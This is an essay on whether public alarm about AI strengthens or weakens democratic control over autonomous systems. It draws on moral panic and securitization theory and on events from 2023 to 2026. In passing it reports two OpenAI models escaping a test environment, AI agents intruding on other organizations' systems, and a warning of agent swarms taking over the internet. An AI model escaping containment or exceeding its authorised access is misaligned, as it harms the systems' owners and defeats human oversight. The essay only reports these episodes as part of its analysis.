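# Public Alarm about AI and the Democratic Governance of Autonomous Systems

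## The dispute and the terms it uses

Researchers, campaigners and policy analysts disagree about whether public fear of artificial intelligence (AI) gives people more or less democratic influence over the rules for machines that act on their own. This question is separate from whether AI is dangerous. The machines include driverless cars, weapons that pick their own targets, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Somebody has to decide how much each machine may do before a person steps in.

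### The terms

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A robotaxi, for example, turns left without anyone approving the turn. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from an agent's capability, and grade agents by the role left to the user. The five roles, from the least autonomous agent to the most, are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

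The US military also defines autonomy by what the human still has to do. Its directive, as summarized by the Congressional Research Service, covers weapons that, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A weapon that can hit only what an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, so the distinction depends on whether the operator or the weapon selects the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. Governments have not agreed on a definition for international talks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, describes the trade-off with agents that can work alone for hours or days: "Having AIs that are more autonomous means less oversight."

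Public alarm is widespread, strongly felt fear of a danger, and it shows in polls, media coverage, protest or votes. Risk discourse is the way people describe and argue about dangers in public, including who speaks and in what terms. When 61 percent of Americans told pollsters in spring 2023 that AI threatens humanity's future, their answers were a sign of alarm, and the way advocates then used the figure was discourse. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented it as "growing public sentiment" that the experts were now affirming. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) presented it as the public's response to hype.

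Democratic governance means rule-making that affected people can influence, contest and reverse through elections, legislatures, courts, hearings or citizens' forums (groups of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, who hear evidence and report their conclusions). In a recent example from New York, Governor Kathy Hochul reversed course on driverless vehicles, and a drivers' group that Uber supports cheered the decision. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) treats the episode as a victory for fear and incumbent interests over a safer technology. Even if that is right, the episode also shows people with a stake in a rule welcoming an elected official's change of mind about it.

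Deliberation is the weighing of reasons and evidence, before a decision, among people who may change their minds. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define it more minimally, as communication that involves "weighing and reflecting on preferences, values and interests" on matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal so that deliberation can be bad and still count as deliberation. They also describe a change in the theory. Early theorists asked participants for reasons, but later ones accepted other relevant considerations, including personal testimony and expressions of emotion, partly because requiring seminar-style argument favors people with more schooling. By that standard, a frightened person who speaks at a hearing and listens to the answers is deliberating, so the presence of fear is not enough to show that deliberation has stopped.

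In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India, online, to consider how AI agents, a type of autonomous system, should behave. Participants read briefing materials that outside organizations had vetted for balance, questioned experts and talked in small groups. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, they favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to those uses given safeguards, such as requiring the agent to ask for approval before it finalizes an action. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part. This was deliberation but hardly democratic governance, since the participants were advising companies and could not make them comply. A Stanford exercise the month before came closer to lawmaking. In *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from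 across the country and 52 from Colorado weighed the proposals in Colorado's consumer AI act.

Deliberation also takes time. Bächtiger and colleagues acknowledge that extensive deliberation can hinder decisive action on an urgent matter, and that it is then reasonable to accept less of it. People who think a catastrophe is a few years away will accept more haste than people who think it is imaginary, so the dispute about fear cannot be fully separated from the dispute about danger.

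### The alarms of 2023 to 2026

The current wave of alarm about AI began in the spring of 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered 31,810 signatures. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks, and on May 30 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. A year later, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI amid disputes over safety, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril." *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses these episodes alongside later ones that drew more attention, including a July letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI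 companies, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a closed test environment, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September.

All sides still argue over the two documents of 2023. The pause letter called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. It listed dangers including propaganda, job losses and the loss of control of civilization, and said that decisions about whether to risk them "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders."

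That demand is democratic, but the letter's proposals for meeting it are less obviously so. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit them. Developers would also work with policymakers to speed up the creation of new regulatory authorities, the tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research. Legislatures would presumably have to create most of this, but the letter does not propose a vote, a public hearing or a citizens' forum. Readers can find support in it as easily for the suspicion that alarm hands power to experts as for the view that alarm is how the public gets a say.

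The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It proposes no policy. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduced in part, explained its brevity by saying that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the organizers hoped to "open up discussion." The announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed hope of bringing existential risk (the danger of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) further into the Overton window (the range of positions a politician can safely hold).

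So the organizers expected alarm to widen the debate, but others soon used the sentence differently. That September Oliver Dowden, the UK's deputy prime minister, quoted it to the UN General Assembly as an "expert consensus" that governments would ignore at their citizens' peril, which seems better suited to ending the debate than to widening it.

### Three positions

Some observers argue that alarm prevents reasoned debate because frightened voters and politicians favor drastic rules. Others argue that it shifts power to the experts, companies and security agencies that claim to understand the danger. A third group disagrees with both and argues that public concern is necessary, because without it legislators have little reason to take on a powerful industry.

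Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, a communications researcher and two policy analysts, belong to the first group. They call the reaction to AI a technopanic, an intense public and political response to a new technology that critics of the response judge out of proportion to the dangers. They object to scare tactics, which they think "often crowd out reasoned deliberation." They do not claim that AI is harmless, and they grant that public pressure on politicians is "not a bad thing in and of itself."

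The complaint about power comes mostly from scholars who criticize the AI industry. Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions that will be hard to undo. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds a commercial motive, since the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent is central to companies' pitch to investors.

Both groups object that talk of catastrophe pushes out a better conversation, but they want opposite responses. On May 1, 2023, forty days after the pause letter, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, published *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, which urged policymakers to "hit pause" on any new law aimed at generative AI until the panic had run its course. Critical scholars generally want more law, directed at the surveillance, bias and labor exploitation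 they see now. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) credits that school with informing the European Union's AI Act. A study showing that talk of extinction distracts legislators would support the objection both groups share, but it would not settle their disagreement over whether to pass new laws.

People who think public concern is necessary also disagree about how much authority it should have. The Center for AI Safety wanted governments and companies to act on what scientists were telling them. The Future of Life Institute went further in a 2025 statement, which now has 134,015 signatures. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in," a condition that gives the public something close to a veto.

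### What "crowding out" can mean

Much of the argument fails to distinguish how afraid people are, what they hear about the danger, and what institutions then do, though each can vary independently of the others. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec interviewed signatories of the pause letter and found that most did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of it, which suggests that a signature is a poor measure of what the signatory fears. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues use this finding against the letter. Similar messages can also produce different reactions. Leike's resignation post drew 6.1 million views, while Coxon's, with much the same warning, drew more than 100 million. Lichtenberg suggests that one cause may be an availability cascade, in which a belief gains plausibility through repetition, whether or not it is true.

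The step from talk or fear to official action is the hardest to observe. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that government policy echoes the assumptions of AI manifestos, but they say it is unclear whether the ideas get there through lobbying, media exposure or some other route. In New York, drivers were concerned for their livelihoods, which is a separate motive from fear of the cars.

"Crowding out" is just as slippery, and it covers at least four claims.

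The simplest argument, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of existential risk reduces attention to the harms AI does now. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time, so extinction may displace discrimination or fraud. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people by varying the headlines they read and then measuring their concerns. This is a good test of whether readers get distracted, but finding out whether editors and ministers do would require data on news stories, hearings and budgets.

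A different claim is that fear makes people reason worse, however much attention they pay. For example, they might stop looking for contrary evidence or accept the first remedy offered. To support this claim, a researcher would need to compare how frightened and calm people handle the same evidence. Showing that a debate was emotional is not enough, because theorists of deliberation now accept that good deliberation can include a good deal of emotion.

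Alarm could also reduce the number of people with a say. Even if everyone were attentive and perfectly rational, decisions could move from a legislature to a closed committee on the ground that the matter is too grave or too technical for anyone else. Oldenburg and Papyshev make this kind of charge when they write that prominent believers in existential risk favor expert-led governance, "sidelining broader democratic deliberation." They closely read three manifesto-style texts, one from each of three camps. This method can establish what people ask for, but finding out who lost their say requires a record of who held authority before and after the alarm.

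Finally, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that policy made at the peak of fear has given the United States some of its worst laws. They cite the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War and the surveillance that followed the attacks of September 11. But examples of bad laws passed in periods of fear are not enough to show that fear makes laws worse. Testing that claim would require also counting the good laws passed in such periods and the bad laws passed without public alarm. It would also require a standard for "worse," and the critics of alarm again disagree about that. For ITIF, the main harm of a bad AI law is the innovation it prevents. A critical scholar might object that the same law regulates an imagined superintelligence while leaving a biased hiring system unregulated.

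## The case that alarm crowds out reasoned debate

People who call the reaction to AI a panic are borrowing an idea from the sociology of crime. In 1964, two groups of British teenagers, the mods and rockers, caused disturbances at seaside towns, and the press and politicians reacted as though something much larger were at stake. Stanley Cohen studied that reaction and called it a moral panic in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes Cohen's outline of how a moral panic develops. The media stereotype a person, group or episode as a threat to society's values. Respectable people denounce it, accredited experts propose solutions, and the trouble then fades or gets worse. Afterward, the panic may survive only in folklore or may lead to new laws.

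In 1994 the sociologists Goode and Ben-Yehuda turned this into five criteria:

- Concern about a group's behavior rises above its usual level.
- Hostility grows toward that group, whose members become "folk devils."
- Consensus forms, in that people widely agree that the threat is real and serious.
- Disproportionality means that the concern exceeds anything a realistic appraisal would support.
- Volatility means that the panic erupts suddenly and may die down just as fast.

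Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five national polls in which between 55 and 77 percent of adults said AI was moving too fast or wanted it to slow down. This consensus is easier to find than a folk devil, a person or group blamed for the threat. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without one. A data center does not fit the role well, but the chief executives of AI companies may.

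Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, adapted the idea in a 2013 law review article. He defines a technopanic as any intense reaction among the public, politicians and academics to a new technology or the way people use it. The definition doesn't require a folk devil or a disproportionate reaction, since an intense reaction can be appropriate. Thierer uses a separate term, threat inflation, for exaggerating a danger.

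### The 2024 primer and its evidence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Taylor Barkley applied both terms to AI in a May 2024 primer for the Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes emerging technologies. Weiss-Blatt studies tech journalism, Thierer works at the R Street Institute, which favors free markets, and Barkley directs public policy at the Abundance Institute. They openly seek "innovation-friendly policy" that addresses actual harms rather than hypothetical ones.

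Critics of AI alarm object to tactics meant to terrify people into extreme measures, and they list several signs of such tactics. One is quasi-religious talk of godlike machines and end times. Another is a string of references to *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings to stop the machines. They also look for calls for sweeping controls, such as surveillance of researchers or military action, and for a failure to discuss the drawbacks of those controls. Their strongest example is an essay in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which urged governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel openly defended panic, arguing that people will not act together against a threat to the species without it.

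They report that a *Financial Times* column about "God-like AI" was the newspaper's most-read story on the day it appeared. A *Guardian* editor said that a feature on AI's worst cases drew five times as many readers as one on its best cases. They add that shrinking newsrooms have little time for subtler coverage. Politicians then respond to what the media publish. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy suggested starting from the assumption that AI wants to kill us. By April 2024, state legislators had introduced nearly 600 AI bills.

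This is good evidence that frightening articles sell, but it does not show how much of the coverage was frightening, because nobody counted. Among polls, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues single out a Monmouth University survey in which the share of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 56 percent in 2023. But Monmouth published the second figure on February 15, 2023, a day before the *New York Times* story about Microsoft's Bing chatbot that they call the turning point in coverage, and five weeks before the pause letter, so the coverage that followed cannot explain the rise. A Pew survey fits their account better. It found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023.

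The bills are also a weak measure, since a bill about deepfakes counts the same as one about extinction. Some of the official actions that Weiss-Blatt and colleagues consider excessive had nothing to do with extinction. Italy suspended ChatGPT over privacy, and two senators wrote to Meta about spam, fraud and malware, the sort of present-day harms the primer wants politicians to look at. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also did not measure deliberation before and after the alarm, so their claim that it crowds out debate rests on the rhetoric itself and on the remembered bad laws of earlier panics.

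### The Tech Panic Cycle

The primer's prediction that the fear will pass comes from a 2023 report by Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF. They describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears rise when a technology is new and news outlets compete to make the most outlandish claim. Fears peak at what ITIF calls the "Height of Hysteria," then decline as people get to know the technology and its benefits, and as markets adapt. The examples are all from creative media. People feared that records would make live shows redundant and that radio would destroy the record industry, and fears about the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema followed the same course.

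ITIF adds that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict those earlier technologies. This claim fits the printing press poorly, since European governments licensed and censored it for centuries.

Three and a half years after ITIF placed generative AI near the peak of the cycle, alarm has not declined. A defender could reasonably answer that AI agents are a new technology and have started a new cycle. But if the cycle can restart at any time, legislators cannot use it to judge how long to wait.

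### The commentary of autumn 2026

The word "panic" became common again in the debate about AI in September 2026. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, and on September 12 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. Within two weeks a number of columnists had responded, several of them with comparisons to COVID. The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) called for a pause on the panic instead of a pause on AI.

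*AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (Hammer, 2026) describes the current mood as "a form of *digital* COVID" and groups the pandemic's lockdowns and school closures with the Salem witch trials. Josh Hammer is senior editor-at-large at *Newsweek*, a fellow of the Edmund Burke Foundation and a policy adviser to the Internet Accountability Project. He accepts that some specific AI regulations are "desirable, even necessary," but opposes an industry-wide halt and the campaign against data centers.

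Hammer's argument is mainly about what a representative is for. Hammer quotes Burke's remark that a representative who sacrifices judgment to the voters' opinion betrays them, and praises President Trump for dismissing the alarm as a hoax. Burke gives the crowding-out argument a respectable precedent, because he thought of Parliament as a place for deliberation, which instructions from frightened constituents would spoil. The argument also leaves those constituents with little role.

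The column's evidence of sudden panic is poor. Hammer cites a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans said AI has the potential to destroy humanity, and calls that a sea change in less than a year, but the earlier poll in the comparison asked about data centers. A similar share of Americans already saw AI as a threat to humanity in spring 2023. Although that poll used different wording, the results show little sign of the volatility that a moral panic requires.

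*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026), subtitled "Rushed regulation is bad regulation," offers a more careful program. Michael Lind, a co-founder of the think tank New America, argues that there is no single AI to regulate, only tools with particular uses in medicine, commerce, communications and defense, and that existing laws for those fields, suitably modified, can deal with the dangers. Lind finds support in Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and who points out that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous products. Khan, though, wants new efforts alongside enforcement of the old laws.

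Lind also doubts that the industry can regulate itself, because self-regulation has mostly succeeded in industries that could do the public little harm. Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute is more hopeful, and in *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) he calls self-regulation the most obvious solution. *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), by Thierer and Nicholas Thielman, also for R Street, attacks a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, Pethokoukis attributes such proposals to a dislike of the disruption that comes with economic dynamism.

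The complaint that alarm crowds out reasoned debate does not come only from opponents of regulation. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer for the plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI training, argues in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) that science-fiction scenarios are "a vessel for fear" and do nothing to guide people toward realistic policy.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the whole argument out, but it can be put together from what they say:

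1. Prominent warnings make AI out to be more dangerous, or the danger nearer or more certain, than the evidence supports.
2. Those warnings spread furthest, because fear attracts readers and because some of the people spreading it gain money or influence.
3. Voters who hear them press politicians to act, and politicians go after whichever harm looks most prominent.
4. Under that pressure legislators weigh costs and alternatives less carefully than they otherwise would.
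5. Fears of new technologies usually fade as people get used to them, so waiting seldom costs much.
6. Legislators should therefore hold back from new AI rules while alarm is high, and deal with harms that have already happened.

The second and third steps are plausible, but they also describe how most issues reach a legislature. The fourth step, which gives the argument its name, has the least support. It needs evidence about how frightened people reason, such as experiments on probability neglect (the tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is). The first and fifth steps can be tested against history and the theory of moral panic.

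### Warnings that proved right

The fifth step depends on which fears the list includes. In October 1924, five workers died of poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made tetraethyl lead, the additive in leaded gasoline. Newspapers called the product "loony gas," New York City banned it, and scientists warned of widespread slow poisoning. A federal committee then found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed, and the public stopped worrying. Public fear rose, peaked and declined as ITIF describes, but the scientists' warning was correct, and the United States spent the last quarter of the twentieth century removing lead from gasoline. The delay was longer for asbestos. A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898, and Britain completed its ban in 1999.

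Hyden's examples of failed doomsdays, which begin with the Mayan calendar, include only fears that did not come true, so they cannot show how often fears fail to come true. Even a complete list of predicted apocalypses would contain only failures, because no one would be alive to write the list if one of the predictions had been correct.

Even the favorable cases support this argument less clearly than they seem to. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues mention the panic over electricity in New York and imagine the damage if policymakers had acted on it. In fact, the city did act. After a live wire killed a lineman above a crowded Manhattan street in 1889, the mayor had dangerous overhead wires cut down. New Yorkers kept electric power and got safer wiring.

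Critics of alarm reply that lead and asbestos both had identifiable victims early on, so a rule of acting on actual harms would have covered them, as would Lind's existing law. In practice the early deaths were not enough to prompt action, partly because manufacturers disputed the link for decades. Hendrix reports that in 2026 agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organizations' systems. A rule about actual harms therefore now applies to autonomous systems, as it hardly did in 2024, which the critics may not welcome. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, answers that the effects of the OpenAI incident were exceptionally limited.

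Extinction is a harder case for the rule, since there would be no early victims to learn from. The critics' best answer is that the precautions are dangerous too. *The Power Grab of the AI Doomers* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) reviews a MIRI paper on how governments could verify a halt to frontier research. The MIRI paper lists 28 possible mechanisms, including polygraphs, sting operations and monitoring of what people type into AI systems. The 2024 primer quotes the researcher Maxwell Tabarrok's line that "Global totalitarianism is its own existential risk." This is a strong argument against a worldwide ban enforced by surveillance, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report accidents. Arguing about "alarm" in general obscures that difference.

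### What the word assumes

Calling a reaction a panic assumes that the fear is excessive, which the first step of the argument is supposed to show. Garland notes that dismissing a reaction as "merely a moral panic" has become a familiar move in public debate, and warns that the extent of a problem is never simply "revealed," because people dispute it like everything else about the problem. Some critics within sociology conclude that nobody can measure disproportion.

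Goode disagrees, and uses the fear of LSD in the 1960s to show how to recognize alarm that is out of proportion to the harm. In 1966 a New Jersey official called the drug a greater danger than the Vietnam War, while alcohol, which was demonstrably harming far more people, caused far less outrage. Goode also lists other signs of disproportionate alarm, including false horror stories, rare outcomes cited as typical, and politicians' proposals to suspend constitutional guarantees.

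The comparison with alcohol works because researchers can count the people each drug harms. They have no human extinctions to count, so the same method cannot show whether fear of extinction is too great. Goode's clues are more useful because readers can check the accuracy of a story about a rogue agent without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. The signs of panic in the 2024 primer are less useful because they include calls for sweeping regulation, which makes it circular to conclude that panic leads to such calls.

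The critics reply that they are describing the response to AI and have never said AI is harmless. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, similarly distinguishes AI safety from AI doom. Sharp goes further and calls the fears of AI leaders "vague and unfalsifiable." But if no evidence could count against a fear, none can show that it is exaggerated. Sharp's stronger argument is that a nuclear launch needs authorization from several people and that most large banks keep backups no network can reach. These safeguards are reasons to worry less, whether or not the alarm is called a "panic."

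### When the builders raise the alarm

In Cohen's account, society's guardians raise the alarm about outsiders, but in September 2026 the people raising it ran the AI companies or had just left them. Admissions against one's own interest normally count as strong evidence, so the critics need to explain why these warnings should be discounted, and their explanations conflict.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues treat much of the companies' alarm as marketing, and quote the AI researcher François Chollet's view that fear makes a product seem powerful. Garland describes a precedent in record producers who tried to start a moral panic about Ecstasy at raves for the free publicity. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, suspects a similar motive, with the alarm aimed at investors. Hammer thinks the opposite, that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman should be a business-school case study in how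 not to sell a product. Both could be right if investors and voters react differently, but neither explanation accounts well for Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic to raise much the same alarm.

Sharp's explanation also covers the employees. It accepts that the warnings are sincere but attributes them to an echo chamber of clever people with little experience of the world outside San Francisco. Sharp says they are "not scientific authorities worthy of deference by default" because of their record. In 2019 Amodei, then at OpenAI, and colleagues thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and it now looks quaint. That example should lower confidence in the next warning, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong, and it need not reassure someone who distrusts the builders. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats the same warnings as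 a reason to question why private companies have this power at all.

Amodei did give a date for one fear in his essay. He warned that within six to twelve months, or by September 2027, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a persistent botnet.

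## The case that alarm moves power to experts, companies and security agencies

A warning that AI agents could take over the internet by September 2027 leaves little time for public hearings. People who believe it may want whoever understands the systems best to act at once, even if that means skipping the usual procedure. Some critics of AI alarm worry about this reaction more than about hysteria. They argue that talk of catastrophe shifts decisions to experts, companies and security agencies, and that this can happen even when voters are calm and the danger is real.

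### How an issue becomes a security matter

This argument draws on the concept of securitization from international relations, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that measures outside normal politics seem justified. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Ole Wæver compared saying "security" to making a bet or a promise, because saying the word is itself an act. An official who calls a development a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it."

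Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde built this into a full theory in *Security* (1998). A speaker, usually a political leader, declares that something is about to destroy a thing people value. The threatened object is most often the state, but it can be a nation or the human species. Speakers tend to describe a point of no return and a way to avoid it. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience accepts it. The relevant audience may be a parliament, the voters or a few generals, depending on the case. Once the audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify steps that would otherwise break the rules, such as secrecy, detention without trial or spending without a vote. The move can succeed even if the government takes none of those steps. Stritzel (2007) quotes a later definition by Buzan and Wæver in which the shared sense of threat only has to enable "a call for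 urgent and exceptional measures."

Securitization theory does not address whether the danger is real. Wæver later called being a security matter "a quality, not of threats but of their handling" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security*). A government can securitize a real invasion or an imaginary plot through the same steps.

The 1995 essay gave the audience a smaller role. Something was a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so," so a minister could make an issue a security problem just by declaring it one. Giving the audience a larger role makes the theory easier to test, since a declaration that everyone ignores no longer counts as successful.

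Wæver usually prefers to return an issue to normal politics, for reasons that go back to Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist governments could treat almost any contact with the West as a threat to the system's survival, and then suppress it. Reformers had to seek change without provoking that response, and West Germany's détente policy tried to reassure the regimes so that they had fewer excuses for it. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!" A ruling elite can change the rules for its challengers by calling an issue a matter of security.

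In the 1980s some activists wanted governments to treat environmental damage as a security issue, because the label mobilizes people so well. Wæver advised against it because the word "security" suggests defense by the state and fits conflicts between opposing wills, whereas most pollution is unintentional. A rogue AI agent falls somewhere between pollution and a hostile army, since people disagree about whether it has aims at all.

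### Britain in 2023

British policy in the autumn of 2023 comes close to a textbook case. The speaker was Dowden, the deputy prime minister, and the threatened object in his UN speech, which quoted the extinction statement, was humanity. He added urgency by saying that "the starting gun has been fired" on a race among companies and countries. The audience fits less well, because he was addressing other governments, and only Parliament and the voters could grant a British minister new powers.

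*Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) describes what the government did around that time. It set up a Frontier AI Taskforce under a technology investor, Ian Hogarth, and recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and several organizations concerned with extinction risk. In September it disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics without a public announcement. At the end of October, 122 non-governmental organizations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to object that industry voices were dominating the debate.

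None of these measures was exceptional in the theory's sense, since governments routinely set up task forces and hold summits. In a speech that October, Sunak mentioned extinction, but he also told people not to lose sleep over the risk and promised that Britain would not rush to regulate. The securitizing move was received respectfully, but nobody used it to suspend a rule. Ministers did start listening to different people. This was a small transfer of power, because an ethics board that can only advise has little to lose, but it is the kind the critics have in mind.

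The task force became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it toward crime and national security. Ministers justified the change by citing criminals and hostile states and hardly mentioned extinction, so security agencies evidently can take an interest in AI without fear of a catastrophe on that scale.

### Warnings as strategy

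Westerstrand and colleagues ask whether the warnings are honest argument. They take their test from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who distinguished communicative action, in which people try to understand each other by giving reasons, from strategic action, in which they try to get their way by other means, such as bargaining, hidden agendas or appeals to authority. A speaker who wants understanding claims that the statement is true, that they mean it, and that it is right by the norms that apply, and a listener can challenge each of these claims.

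They apply the test to what they call the existential threat argument, that AI surpassing human intelligence is possible, perhaps inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls it. They conclude that the argument fails on all three counts. They chose examples rather than drawing a sample of texts, and these include the pause letter, the extinction statement, comments by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Dowden's speech.

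The best evidence from Westerstrand and colleagues concerns the sincerity of those raising the alarm. OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman publicly called for regulation. Elon Musk signed the pause letter while apparently investing in his own AI company. The researchers admit that they cannot know anyone's motives and that some of the people who warn of extinction probably believe it. Their evidence is about the heads of companies, and it applies poorly to academics who signed the same statements or employees who resigned.

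The argument about truth is weaker. Westerstrand and colleagues hold that superhuman machine intelligence is a confused idea, because intelligence belongs to living beings who share a world with others and cannot be reduced to the workings of matter. They may be right about the word, but the danger depends little on it. The AI agents that intruded on other organizations' systems in 2026 did not have to be intelligent in this sense to do so, and an agent could also escape control without being intelligent in this sense.

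In Habermas's theory, someone who sincerely says something false is still arguing in good faith, not strategically, as long as listeners can challenge the statement and get reasons in return. By that standard, the problem with Dowden's speech is how it used experts. Dowden disclaimed any expertise and pointed to the words of hundreds of scientists, so anyone who disagreed had nobody in the room to argue with.

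### Urgency and the room for choice

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) traces similar effects through 31 texts, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. Thirteen are by AI enthusiasts, ten by people who expect catastrophe, and five by critics of both camps, while three present several views. The paper closely examines the texts' assumptions and what these mean for democratic politics.

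The texts often refer to "humanity," as though AI affected everyone equally. People organize politically around interests that others do not share, so this language makes it harder for groups such as the poorly paid workers who label training data to press their own claims. The texts also often describe AI as developing by itself, which leaves citizens able only to react and obscures the people at the companies who decide its direction. Finally, the texts predict the future with confidence and call for immediate action. Democratic procedure is too slow for that, so the call favors those who can move quickly, meaning the companies, "perhaps in concert with compliant policy-makers, but certainly not citizens."

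Enthusiasts share most of these habits, which complicates the case against alarm. An investor who says AI will save the world and must not be delayed leaves as little time for a vote as a scientist who says it will end the world. Even the critics among the 31 call for action now. If certainty and haste are what limit the public's choices, hope can limit them as fear does, and calming the public would not give it much more say while the companies kept up their pace.

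Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also argue that the urgency lacks a technical basis, because AI models perform poorly on problems unlike their training data. Much of their evidence for this concerns GPT-4, and AI has since advanced far faster than that evidence suggested. The political argument can hold without the technical claim, but its defenders then have to explain how democratic control could work faster. The study also gives no example of a legislature losing the power to make a decision it used to make.

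More public argument about AI may not help either. Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025) introduces a collection of research, edited by Anna Jobin, Noortje Marres and two colleagues, on what such controversies do for democracy. Arguments about "AI" in general might do little, because no particular person or body has to respond to them. When residents object to their police force's facial recognition cameras, by contrast, the police chief has to respond and the council can cut the budget.

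### Experts by numbers, and lock-in

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many include numerical estimates. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that a certain type of AI system could reduce the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. The reviewers think such figures make guesses look like measurements, and make the people who produce them look like people officials should consult.

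This is a plausible account of how experts gain influence, and it is more specific than general complaints about hype. But someone who gives a number is also easier to challenge than someone who warns of a "grave danger," because a critic can ask where the 0.05 percent comes from.

Bareis and colleagues make the bolder claim that the catastrophe narrative is creating "political lock-in effects." Oldenburg and Papyshev credit Bareis and Christian Katzenbach with an earlier argument about lock-in, that national visions of AI reinforce themselves because investments require returns and promises have to be kept. A country that has spent heavily on one vision then finds it hard to change course.

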